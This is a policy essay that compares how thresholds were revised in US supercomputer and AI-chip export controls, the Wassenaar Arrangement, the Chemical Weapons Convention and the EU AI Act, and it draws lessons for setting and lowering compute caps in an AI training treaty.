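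From January 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers by risk. Buyers in the first tier needed no licence, and buyers in the fourth could get almost nothing. Most of the argument was about the third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Israel. The table shows the threshold that defined a supercomputer until 1994 and the licence threshold for the third tier after that.

| Announced | Threshold in MTOPS | Hardware around that time |
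|---|---|---|
| Before 1994 | 195 | Many personal computers exceeded this by 1997 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | A single chip reached about 1,300 in 1997 |
| October 1995 | 2,000 for military users, 7,000 for civilian users | Laptops were about to pass 2,000 in autumn 1999 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 and 12,300 | Officials judged machines of up to 6,500 too common to control |
| February 2000 | 12,500 and 20,000 | Officials expected single chips of 2,500 to 5,000 that year |
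| August 2000 | 28,000 for all users | Clusters of ordinary machines had reached about 70,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Pentium III chips ran at about 930 to 2,630 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Most new desktops ran at 6,000 to 12,000 in 2004 |

Chip speed rose fairly steadily, while the threshold rose in steps and stayed flat for a long stretch in the late 1990s. The Commerce official's rule of thumb in 1997 was that chips doubled in capability every 18 months, or about fortyfold in eight years. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted seven revisions of the threshold between 1993 and January 2002. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), these revisions raised the threshold nearly a thousandfold, mostly in the last two years of that period.

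The threshold rose from well below the performance of ordinary hardware to well above it. The new limit of 85,000 MTOPS was more than thirty times the speed of the fastest Pentium III, according to figures in the Arms Control Association's *Clinton Revises Computer Export Control Regulations*. Officials had switched from comparing the limit with single chips to comparing it with servers containing many chips.

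The long period in which the limit stayed at 2,000 MTOPS caused the most embarrassment. In 1997 the Commerce official predicted that this limit would cover video games within a year or two. In July 1999, at the White House's *Press Briefing by Chief of Staff John Podesta, Commerce Secretary William Daley* (1999), Daley showed reporters a PlayStation that would go on sale that holiday season and that the existing rules would have controlled. Podesta added that laptops above 2,000 MTOPS would be available by mail order that autumn for a few thousand dollars.

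At the same briefing, John Hamre, the deputy defense secretary, questioned how much speed mattered. The United States had designed its stealth fighter on the equivalent of a 100 MTOPS machine, and a slower computer could do the same work if it ran for longer. A compute threshold avoids this weakness because it counts the total operations in a training run, however long the run takes.

### The wait for Congress

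Congress tightened the rules for the third tier in November 1997, through the National Defense Authorization Act for the 1998 fiscal year. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before shipping a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country. If any of the reviewing departments objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The president could raise the 2,000 MTOPS figure, but only 180 days after sending Congress a report justifying the change. Congress did not have to approve the new figure, but the delay gave it time to pass a law blocking it.

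In July 1999 the administration raised the civilian licence threshold to 12,300 MTOPS with almost no delay. It put off the military threshold of 6,500 MTOPS until 23 January 2000, to match the notification level (Federal Register 1999). Apple launched its Power Mac G4 desktop between those dates. Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* recounts that even the slowest model counted as a supercomputer, and that Apple could not export it freely to some 50 countries until January. Apple used the ban in its advertising.

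A year later, the delay left a new notification level in force for only 22 days. The president reported to Congress on 30 August 2000 that the level should rise from 12,500 to 28,000 MTOPS, and the Federal Register (2000) set the effective date at 26 February 2001. By then the president had already announced an increase to 85,000 MTOPS. Congress had meanwhile cut the wait to 60 days, and the 85,000 level took effect on 20 March, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *High Performance Computer Export*.

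The computer industry wanted something more predictable. A reporter at the 1999 briefing mentioned proposals to tie the limit to the fastest computer in America or to whatever was widely available. Hamre replied that the national security agencies had opposed automatic indexing because somebody had to judge what each advance meant for security. They preferred a review every six months. *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), from the Bureau of Export Administration, repeated that promise. The government kept that pace for four rounds, from July 1999 to January 2001. The next revision came a year later, and the one after that came four years later. If treaty drafters want regular reviews, they should put the interval in the text, where a new government can't quietly drop it.

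Exporters bore most of the cost when a revision came late. Podesta estimated that American companies could lose nearly $4 billion in sales over four years without the 1999 changes. Companies facing such losses had a strong reason to press for the next increase, and they were well organised. In August 2001 an industry coalition wrote to ask for a higher limit, and the president announced one five months later.

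A falling cap on AI training would reverse these incentives. Each month of delay would benefit AI companies and could harm people through models that the cap should have prevented. Those people can't know in advance who they are, and no trade association represents them. The 180-day wait gave security officials and their allies in Congress time to object to a looser rule, but under a falling cap, a waiting period would help opponents of a stricter one. If algorithmic efficiency grew threefold a year, a compute threshold lowered after the same wait would be 1.7 times too high on the day it took effect. At tenfold a year, it would be about three times too high.

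### How officials chose the numbers

The 1997 law required the president's report to cover whether other countries already sold computers between the old and new thresholds, every significant military use of computers at the new level, and the effect of those uses on national security. GAO repeatedly found the reports inadequate.

The increase to 190,000 MTOPS in January 2002 is the best-documented case. The president's report predicted that ten named companies would soon sell servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors that could approach that speed. GAO contacted the companies and found that only one, Unisys, was making such a server by May, and that some of the others had no plans to. Officials had relied on what industry told them, and senior Commerce Department staff said they lacked the resources for a formal study of foreign supply.

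The existing limit also held back few sales. In 2001 the Commerce Department received 16 applications to export computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved all but one.

GAO found that computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98 per cent of the Defense Department's military computing needs, so the limit restricted very little that an army would want to do. Defense officials acknowledged that they had based the number on the market and on what they thought they could control, not on what people could do with the machines.

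The State Department conceded that the report had shortcomings but argued that its main conclusion still held: a limit on single machines no longer achieved much, because buyers could link many uncontrolled computers into a cluster. GAO had made a similar argument in *Export Controls* (2000), which called the system ineffective because clusters of readily available machines had reached about 70,000 MTOPS when the limit was 28,000. Yet in 2002 GAO objected that a higher limit would give countries computers they had struggled to build for themselves. The two positions are compatible, because clusters were harder to run than to build, and a Defense Department analysis of October 2001 had found that they did not match purpose-built machines. But the two positions support different policies, and nobody had measured how much of an advantage the better machines still gave.

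The next revision had the same problem. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold Does Not Fully* (2006) reports that agencies had collected a lot of data but had not recorded how they used it to set the new limit. The change removed controls on all but one of the 29 computers that the Commerce Department had licensed with extensive conditions since 2002. Defense officials replied that technology moved too fast for anyone to list every possible military use.

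This record is discouraging for a treaty that relies on a duty to give reasons. The president submitted a report each time, GAO criticised it, and the new threshold took effect anyway. Congress had asked for an analysis that the agencies considered impractical, and set no penalty for omitting it. A technical body that revises a compute threshold should have to publish its method in enough detail for another government to repeat the calculation. Drafters should ask only for evidence that the body can realistically collect.

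The officials' answer about the market shows that their concern had shifted from security to what they could still enforce. That was reasonable for an export list, since controlling a widely available product achieves little. But under a training cap, the lowest enforceable threshold may be far above the highest safe one, and a body that reports only the enforceable threshold would hide how much risk remains.

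### Replacing the unit

The unit, MTOPS, was also out of date by then. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, had already judged it a poor basis for controls, but the government kept using it for another decade.

The 1997 law was part of the reason, because it named this measure of performance. In 2002 the commerce secretary, Donald Evans, told GAO that replacing MTOPS would require changing the statute. In the end, the administration sent Congress its usual report, waited 60 days and switched units in April 2006. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, had thought the switch might need congressional approval. A treaty could avoid this uncertainty with a revision clause that covers the unit and the counting rule as well as the number.

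The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that MTOPS included operations on short numbers, which cheap processors had begun to perform in large quantities for sound and video. Counting these operations overstated the processors' usefulness for scientific work by as much as a factor of two. The unit also understated the power of vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole series of numbers at once and which mattered most for national security. A high score therefore no longer reliably identified the machines that officials wanted to control. Raising the limit could not fix that, because it would have exempted the sensitive machines along with the ordinary ones.

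The replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance, counts only floating-point operations on numbers of at least 64 bits. It then multiplies each processor's peak speed by a weight:

adjusted peak performance = 0.9 × speed of vector processors + 0.3 × speed of other processors

The result is in weighted teraflops when speeds are measured in trillions of operations per second. The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops, which a vector machine reached at a peak of about 0.83 trillion operations per second and a cluster of ordinary processors reached at 2.5 trillion. Officials described the 0.3 weight for ordinary processors as a rough approximation of how the two types compared across a range of applications.

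The new unit suited the supercomputers of 2006 but later gave low scores to the chips that mattered for AI. NVIDIA's A100, released in 2020, performs up to 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers but fewer than 20 trillion on 64-bit numbers, so it scored only about 6 weighted teraflops, against a limit that had risen to 29 by 2018. Officials had stopped counting operations on shorter numbers because they made consumer chips look too powerful, and AI developers then came to rely on those operations. Treaty drafters should expect a similar problem, because they will choose a measure that fits current training methods and can't know which of the operations they exclude will matter later.

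### AI chips designed to fit under the limit

When the United States restricted sales of AI chips to China on 7 October 2022, it needed yet another measure. The rule covered a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 and had a connection speed to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The score was the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processed. The A100 scored 4,992 (312 × 16) and had a connection speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

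About a month later NVIDIA was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing speed as the A100 but a connection speed of 400 gigabytes per second. It followed with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Slower connections make it harder to train on many chips at once, but DeepSeek's engineers worked around much of the problem.

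The Commerce Department closed this gap in October 2023, a year after the first rule. It dropped the connection-speed test and added one for performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area. Without a density test, a company could have split one powerful chip into several small ones that each stayed under the limit. NVIDIA then designed the H20, which scored 2,368 when the relevant limit was 2,400. The H20 was much slower than the H100 at training, but its memory was faster, which made it good at running trained models.

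In April 2025 the government told NVIDIA it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and NVIDIA expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on stock and commitments it could no longer use. That summer the government agreed to grant licences in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the far more powerful H200 for a 25 per cent share. Under a January 2026 rule, officials consider applications case by case for chips that score below 21,000 and stay under a memory speed limit. The H200 scores about 15,800. Chips above the old limit of 4,800 still need a licence, but for many of them the government no longer presumes refusal.

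SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, observed in mid-2026 that the Trump administration had kept or expanded earlier controls on China while also using them as leverage in trade talks. A threshold that one government sets alone can change for reasons unrelated to hardware, which is an argument for a treaty figure that no party can bargain away on its own.

Chip designers could adapt quickly because the first rule was based on a feature they could easily weaken. A limit on total training compute is harder to game, but developers still have an incentive to look for gaps in it, and they can act sooner than officials. NVIDIA took about a month to release the A800, while the government took a year to revise its rule. When products comply with a limit and still do most of what it was meant to prevent, officials have to change what they measure, because changing the number alone won't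 help.

### A shared list that one member can block

Export controls work poorly if other suppliers sell what one country refuses to. Since 1996, countries have coordinated them mainly through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of 42 states that includes the United States, Russia, India and most of Europe, but not China. Its members maintain a common list of weapons and of civilian goods with military uses, including computers. They change the list by consensus, but each government decides which exports to license.

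Because the list does not bind its members, a government can depart from it. In January 2002, the United States raised its computer threshold to 190,000 MTOPS without the group's agreement, while the other members stayed at 28,000. This gave American exporters an advantage over their competitors, and State Department officials worried that it would make consensus on other matters harder to reach. The other members accepted the American figure that December (Bureau of Industry and Security, *High Performance Computer Update*, 2003), so the largest supplier had in effect revised the shared threshold on its own.

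Tightening the list has been much harder since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Russia has used the consensus rule to veto new entries, and the other members can't expel it because the arrangement has no expulsion procedure and adding one would require Russia's consent. The process was already slow before the war. *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that the members hold one plenary a year and can take up to three years to add a technology.

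Members have still made some updates despite the veto. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), they revised entries on lasers, cameras and seabed surveying equipment, and removed some temperature sensors that no longer had military significance. The proposals that failed mattered more. SIPRI counts several major ones since 2022, and lists quantum computers, semiconductors and 3D printing among the subjects that members discussed in the group and then controlled outside it.

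### Matching controls outside the list

Like-minded governments responded by writing the blocked proposals into their own laws. France adopted national controls on quantum computers and advanced semiconductors in February 2024. Britain followed in March and Canada in June, and Japan, the Netherlands and Norway took similar steps that autumn. In September the United States rewarded cooperation by dropping the licence requirement for exports of certain controlled technologies to countries that had adopted equivalent controls. Eleven countries qualified for at least some of the 24 technologies covered.

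This took longer to arrange inside the European Union, where goods move freely between members. A company could buy a machine in a country that controlled it, ship it to one that did not, and export it from there. In May 2024, ministers committed to further work on putting the blocked controls into EU law, according to Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024). The EU has since adopted some of them. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* describes a growing number of states doing the same in 2025.

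By 2026 the system was partly working. Members still met, used the group to discuss new technologies, and relied on its list for most items. Proposals for a separate organisation without Russia had gained little support, partly because many countries' laws refer to the existing list and some European governments did not want a group that seemed aimed at China. But the United States had become a less reliable partner. In March 2025 its Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and sharply reduced contact with foreign governments on export controls. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress, would have the United States work with its partners to align controls on chipmaking equipment, but SIPRI reports that some American observers expect this effort to fail unless Washington resumes negotiations.

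National controls can work without Russia's cooperation because Russia supplies few of the goods in question, and the countries that make most of the world's advanced semiconductors and chipmaking equipment can restrict them without its help. Parties to a compute treaty would be in a weaker position if the United States or China blocked a lower threshold. The others could still adopt the lower threshold at home, but the largest AI developers would remain under the old one, and states that had lowered their own limits would fall further behind.

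They could copy the American licence exception and sell advanced chips and chipmaking equipment freely only to states that had adopted the lower threshold. That would put some pressure on China, which still depends on foreign equipment for its best chips, and on the United States, whose companies rely on factories in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands. However, those suppliers depend heavily on American customers, technology and, in Taiwan's case, military support, so they would be reluctant to join.

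## The Chemical Weapons Convention: changes that pass unless a state objects

Any member of the Wassenaar Arrangement can block a change to the shared control list by withholding its agreement. Under the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, a technical change passes unless a state objects within 90 days, and the other parties can outvote an objection. The convention has 193 parties, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague inspects their chemical plants. MIRI's staff had this convention in mind when they suggested an easier procedure for technical changes to their own draft treaty.

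### Two ways to change the treaty

*Article XV* makes the main text very hard to amend. One-third of the parties must support holding a special conference. A majority of all parties, at least 97 of the 193, must then vote for the amendment, and none may vote against it. The amendment takes effect for all parties once every state that voted for it has ratified it.

The annexes contain the lists of chemicals, the quantities that companies must declare and the inspection rules. The parties can change them by a simplified procedure if the changes are "related only to matters of an administrative or technical nature":

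1. A state sends its proposal to the OPCW's Director-General, who forwards it to all parties.
2. Within 60 days, the Director-General evaluates what the change would do to the treaty and its implementation.
3. The Executive Council, which has 41 member states, considers whether the change qualifies as technical and recommends adoption or rejection. It has 90 days.
4. The recommendation becomes final unless a party objects within another 90 days.
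5. If a party does object, the conference of the parties decides at its next session. It seeks consensus first, and if that fails it can decide by two-thirds of those voting.
6. An approved change takes effect for every party 180 days after the Director-General announces it, unless the Council or the conference chooses a different period.

No state has to ratify the change, and none can opt out. In 2019 the Council acted exactly 90 days after it received the first proposal to change the lists, so it apparently counts its 90 days from the proposal rather than the evaluation. If so, an unopposed change takes about a year.

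If no state objects, the Council's recommendation stands, whether it is to adopt the change or reject it. A single state can therefore delay a change that the Council supports or keep one under consideration after the Council has recommended rejecting it.

Article XV excludes some parts of the annexes from this procedure. Most of them concern challenge inspections, in which one state demands a short-notice inspection of a site in another. The others are the general principles for handling confidential information and the rules that protect sensitive sites during inspections. The parties can change these only by amendment, which any one of them can veto. The drafters kept this veto where foreign inspectors might see military secrets, though they gave it up for the lists of chemicals.

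### The additions of 2019

The convention has three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Schedule 1 has the strictest rules and covers chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons. The parties used the simplified procedure for small changes to the inspection annex, but they did not change the schedules for more than twenty years.

One gap was the Novichoks, a group of nerve agents the Soviet Union had developed. Western governments knew about them by the 1990s. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) reports that these governments kept the agents out of the negotiations to protect their intelligence sources and to avoid publicising a new kind of weapon. In March 2018 somebody used a Novichok to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury, England. That summer a woman in a nearby town died after spraying herself from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the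 agent. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement.

Russia was nevertheless among the first to call for a change to the schedules. In April 2018 it asked the Director-General to draft one (Kelle 2022, *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*), but only a formal proposal from a state can start the procedure. Two rival proposals followed that autumn. The dates in the table come mainly from the OPCW's *Report of the Twenty-Fourth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2019).

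| Step | Joint proposal by the United States, Canada and the Netherlands | Russian proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | 16 October 2018 | 30 November 2018 |
| Director-General's evaluation | 14 December 2018 | 29 January 2019 |
| Executive Council | 14 January 2019: recommends adoption by consensus | 25 February 2019: votes, and the proposal fails |
| Objection | 9 April 2019, by Russia | 9 April 2019, by Burundi |
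| Conference | 27 November 2019: adopts by consensus | 27 November 2019: adopts a modified version by consensus |
| Effect | 7 June 2020 | 7 June 2020 |

The joint proposal listed two families of Novichoks. Russia's had five parts. These included narrower versions of those two families, as well as some carbamates, which are unrelated agents that the United States had studied during the Cold War. The OPCW's staff found that the fifth part did not meet the treaty's criteria for Schedule 1. Because Russia had submitted all five parts as a package, its whole proposal failed in the Council.

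In January, Russia had dissociated itself from the Council's consensus on the joint proposal but had not blocked it. It objected only in April, after its own package failed and five days before the deadline. Later that month it suggested merging the two texts. The joint proposal's sponsors refused, and in September Russia dropped the fifth part of its package. By the time the conference opened, nobody spoke openly against either proposal, according to the CWC Coalition's *The 24th Conference of States Parties* (2019), a series of daily reports. The chair adopted both with one stroke of the gavel.

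Without Russia's objection, the joint proposal would have become final on 14 April 2019 and taken effect around mid-October. The objection delayed it by about eight months, and it took effect 600 days after it was proposed.

Russia probably could not have won a vote. The day after the conference adopted the additions, it passed the OPCW's budget by 106 votes to 19, with Russia and China against. The budget was a different issue, because it paid for investigators who identify the users of chemical weapons, but Russia and its allies fell far short of the one-third they needed to block a decision. An objection under Article XV gives a state time and some bargaining power, and Russia used both to get most of its own list adopted.

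In August 2020, two months after the additions took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with a nerve agent that was still not on any of the schedules. Kelle notes that the agent combined features of several newly listed ones. Its absence from the schedules did not make its use legal, because the convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, listed or not. The schedules mainly determine what states must declare and open to inspection.

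### A percentage that took twelve years

The negotiators also left one threshold for the conference to decide. Plants that make or use more than a set amount of a Schedule 2 chemical have to declare it. The treaty generally exempts mixtures that contain only a low concentration of the chemical, but it doesn't define "low".

The convention took effect in April 1997 without a concentration limit, and governments chose their own. In 1999, the OPCW's *Guidelines for Provisions Regarding Scheduled Chemicals in Low Concentrations* acknowledged that these differences could lead to uneven inspections, but still described the limit as "yet to be determined". In May 2000 the parties agreed on 30 per cent for most of the chemicals concerned. They could not agree on a limit for amiton, PFIB and BZ, which make up Schedule 2A, the more toxic part of the list.

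The OPCW's scientific advisers reported on those three in early 2001, but states still disagreed in 2009, when one group wanted a limit of 1 per cent and another wanted about 30 per cent. In a leaked cable from March of that year, *CWC* (2009), the US State Department instructed its diplomats to say that more technical discussion would not produce agreement and that both sides needed "political flexibility". The United States was willing to accept 10 per cent if everyone else did.

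The parties agreed in December 2009, more than twelve and a half years after the treaty took effect. The OPCW's *Guidelines Regarding Low-Concentration Limits* (2009) exempt mixtures with 1 per cent or less of a Schedule 2A chemical. They exempt mixtures with more than 1 and up to 10 per cent only if the plant handles less of the chemical in a year than the inspection threshold, which is ten times the declaration threshold. Each camp got part of what it wanted, because the strict limit applies to large plants and a looser one to small plants.

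The guidelines asked states to apply the rule "as soon as practicable" under their own constitutional processes. The United States had used a 30 per cent threshold since 1999 to match its export rules, and a 1998 law barred officials from requiring reports on mixtures below 10 per cent. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Impact of Reducing the Mixture Concentration Threshold* (2011) therefore warned that the full rule would need new legislation. No such legislation had passed by July 2023, when the Bureau lowered the threshold to 10 per cent, the minimum the 1998 law allowed. The table applies the three rules to a chemical that plants must declare above 100 kg a year.

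| Concentration in the mixture | Amount of the chemical per year | OPCW rule of 2009 | US rule until July 2023 | US rule since then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 500 kg | Declare | Exempt | Declare |
| 8% | 500 kg | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| 8% | 1,500 kg | Declare | Exempt | Exempt |

Cost can't explain the delay. In the Federal Register's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2023), the Bureau expected the change to add few, if any, reports from American companies. Other countries have been slow too. In July 2025 the OPCW was still asking governments whether they had adopted the 2009 rule, in its *Fifteenth Survey on the Implementation of Decision C-14/DEC.4* (2025).

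A compute treaty should contain an initial threshold, even a poor one, because without one each government can choose its own. A fixed number in national law can also delay a revision. If Congress exempted all training runs below 10^23 FLOP, the United States could not apply a lower treaty threshold until Congress changed the law, even if the parties had agreed to it quickly.

### Silence and a falling threshold

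Even an unopposed change would be slow compared with the pace of AI progress. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a compute threshold that was right on the day of the proposal would be almost three times too high after the 360 days that Article XV allows. After the 600 days that the 2019 additions took, it would be six times too high, or 44 times if efficiency grew tenfold a year. The wait after approval accounts for half of the 360 days, and the Council can shorten it. A compute treaty could also shorten the other steps, since its technical body would already have the test results.

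Objections are a bigger problem. A single party to the Chemical Weapons Convention can object without giving reasons, whereas a majority of states must object to stop a rise in the airline compensation limits. If a compute threshold were lowered under the Convention's procedure, a government that wanted looser rules could object to every cut on the last permitted day and delay each one by up to a year, until the parties' next conference. Cuts would then depend on a yearly two-thirds vote. The silence procedure would still save time on changes that no government cares much about, such as corrections to the counting rule for an unusual chip.

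The right to revive a rejected proposal might be more useful. Suppose the United States and China dominated a treaty's council, and the council recommended against lowering the threshold. Under a clause like Article XV, any other party could object and put the proposal to a vote at the conference of all the parties. The two governments probably wouldn't sign a treaty with that clause unless the conference's voting rule protected them.

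The 2019 compromise would also be hard to repeat for a compute threshold. The parties could adopt both proposals because each added entries to a list, but a treaty can't set the same limit at both 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. The low-concentration rule is a closer precedent, and it suggests a compromise based on tiers. States that disagreed about the two figures might ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and allow runs between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP only under inspection.

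### Whether a lower threshold is a technical change

Under rules like these, two-thirds of the parties could impose a lower compute threshold on the rest if the change counted as technical. Otherwise it would need an amendment, which one negative vote can defeat. A government that wanted to keep the old threshold would therefore have a strong reason to call the change political. Under Article XV, the conference decides whether the change is technical in the same decision as the proposal, so the objecting state could lose on both the classification and the threshold.

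The 2019 additions show that states can approve a change as a technical one even during a bitter political dispute. The OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) refers to the Salisbury poisoning, yet finds that the joint proposal met the requirements for the simplified procedure. The parties had agreed criteria to apply, set out in the *Annexure on Chemicals*, which require them to consider, for example, whether anyone has developed or used a chemical as a weapon. The criteria also let the OPCW's staff reject the fifth part of Russia's proposal for a reason that did not depend on who had proposed it.

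But those additions imposed little on anyone, because the agents had no reported peaceful uses and using them as weapons was already illegal. Lowering the threshold of a training ban would outlaw work that companies had been doing legally, perhaps at a cost of billions of dollars, and could affect the military balance. Such a change would be hard to describe as related *only* to technical matters. The parties needed a political compromise even to decide which mixtures of three little-used chemicals a factory has to report.

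Whether revising the threshold is a technical or a political decision depends partly on what the treaty says the threshold is for. If the main text fixes a level of capability that no model may exceed, working out how much compute now reaches that level is largely a technical task, although published estimates differ enough that politics could influence the result. Choosing a different level of capability would be political however the treaty is read. If a treaty gives a number without stating its purpose, as MIRI's articles do, every revision is a decision about how much AI to allow.

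Drafters could avoid some of the argument over whether a change qualifies for the simplified procedure by naming the threshold in the revision clause. Article XV does this for the schedules by stating that all changes to the Annex on Chemicals go through that procedure, though the conference still checked in 2019 that the joint proposal qualified. The United States and China might prefer to list the threshold among the provisions excluded from the procedure, next to the equivalent of challenge inspections, which would give each of them a veto over every cut to the threshold.

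## Compute thresholds in European and American law

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a technical change passes unless a state objects. The European Union's AI Act has a similar procedure for changing its compute threshold, except that no single government can object. The act and the American measures that use compute thresholds impose duties such as testing and reporting for large models, but none of them bans a training run.

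### The European threshold as a presumption

According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the official text as of 27 July 2026, regulators must presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and so poses a systemic risk. The developer may still train and sell the model, but must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

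*Recital 111*, in the preamble to the EU AI Act, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It calls 10^25 FLOP an "initial threshold". Under the recital's definition, the threshold should rise as the leading models use more compute. If that compute grows fourfold each year, the threshold should rise 64-fold between December 2023, when EU negotiators agreed on the act, and December 2026.

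A company can contest the presumption. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the company to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. With the notification, the company may argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the extra duties end when the Commission informs the company that it accepts the argument. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold.

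### Designating a model below the threshold

The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria are in Annex XIII of the act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces as *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*. They include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, the training compute, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users. The annex presumes that a model has a large impact on the market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

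The Commission could use this power on a distilled model, which may need little training compute of its own. The developer can ask for a reassessment six months later if it has new reasons.

The EU threshold mainly determines who bears the burden of proof. A company whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must show that the model does not pose a systemic risk. For models below the threshold, the Commission must show that they do. An outdated threshold places the burden on the wrong party for some models, but officials and companies can still correct the result case by case.

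A treaty could borrow designation for rules on releasing or using models, where it would help address capability gains from distillation and post-training. It would do little for a ban on training, because the evidence needed to designate a model usually appears only after somebody has trained it. Each designation would also single out one company and, by extension, its country. Governments might find that harder to accept from an international body than a lower threshold that applied to everyone.

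### How the Commission can change the number

A delegated act is a rule that the Commission adopts under a power in an EU law, to supplement the law or change its less essential parts. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold this way "in light of evolving technological developments", when that is necessary for the number to reflect the state of the art. *Chapter XI* of the act sets out the procedure:

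1. The Commission consults experts chosen by each member state.
2. It adopts the new threshold and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments vote.
3. Either institution can object within three months, and either can extend that period by another three.
4. If neither objects, the threshold takes effect. It can take effect sooner if both confirm that they won't object.

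To object to the Commission's change to the threshold, Parliament needs a majority of all its members, and the Council needs a qualified majority, which requires the support of governments representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. France and Germany could not block a change by themselves. Neither institution can amend the Commission's figure, so each can only accept it or object and keep the old one.

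Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power at any time, though any threshold already in force remains. Otherwise the power lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless either institution opposes renewal.

A threshold takes effect three to six months after the Commission adopts it. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, they would grow by a factor of 1.4 to 2 in that time. An adjustment under the Montreal Protocol normally takes at least a year from proposal to effect, but the Commission's three to six months do not include its preparation time.

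The article gives little guidance on where to set the threshold. It mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware, which can be reasons to move the threshold in opposite directions. As Ansari points out, it has no formula for automatic adjustment.

The article also sets no deadline, which makes the Commission's duty hard to enforce. By contrast, a 2012 EU law on biocides required the Commission to adopt criteria for identifying hormone-disrupting chemicals by 13 December 2013. The Commission missed the deadline, Sweden sued, and in December 2015 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law. The criteria followed only in September 2017. A government that sued over the compute threshold would first have to prove that a revision had become necessary.

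### Two years without a revision

The European Commission has had the power to amend the threshold since August 2024. In early 2025 it mentioned changing the value or adding further thresholds as possibilities. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Inside the EU's headache to designate AI models 'with systemic risk'*, reported that reinforcement learning and more efficient training were already undermining compute as a measure, and that the search for alternatives had begun.

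The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 kept the 10^25 threshold and added a lower one. They generally treat a model as general-purpose, and so subject to the act's basic duties, if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission's April consultation draft had set this figure at 10^22, so the Commission raised it tenfold in about three months. Neither Parliament nor the Council had a right to object, because the guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

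Under the same guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Because this limit is a ratio, it rises as models get larger, without anyone revising it.

The European Commission also put its rules for counting training compute in an annex to these guidelines. Within the limits of the law, it could therefore change which models exceed 10^25 FLOP without a delegated act. For example, a model's total depends on whether the rules count the compute used to produce synthetic data, which is training data generated by another model. The recital includes this compute, whereas Erben and colleagues would normally leave it out. Including it would double the total for a developer that used as much compute generating data as training on it.

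Erben and colleagues wrote their study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, which published it with a note that it did not represent the Commission's position. They recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. They advised setting each new threshold about twice as high as current models would suggest, to allow for growth until the next review. Because a training run takes two to six months, they also wanted regulators to publish non-binding forecasts of future thresholds, so that a company would not start a run under one rule and finish it under another.

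They considered tying the threshold to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of its compute. They doubted that this would work well on its own, because companies could influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose and when, and because it would ignore gains in algorithmic efficiency. They leaned towards a permanent body that would continuously assess the threshold. They saw lowering it as a last resort, because that would bring in many older models.

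Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany had pushed to raise the threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and that the Commission planned to brief member states in September. An internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026 and gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still had not committed to an update.

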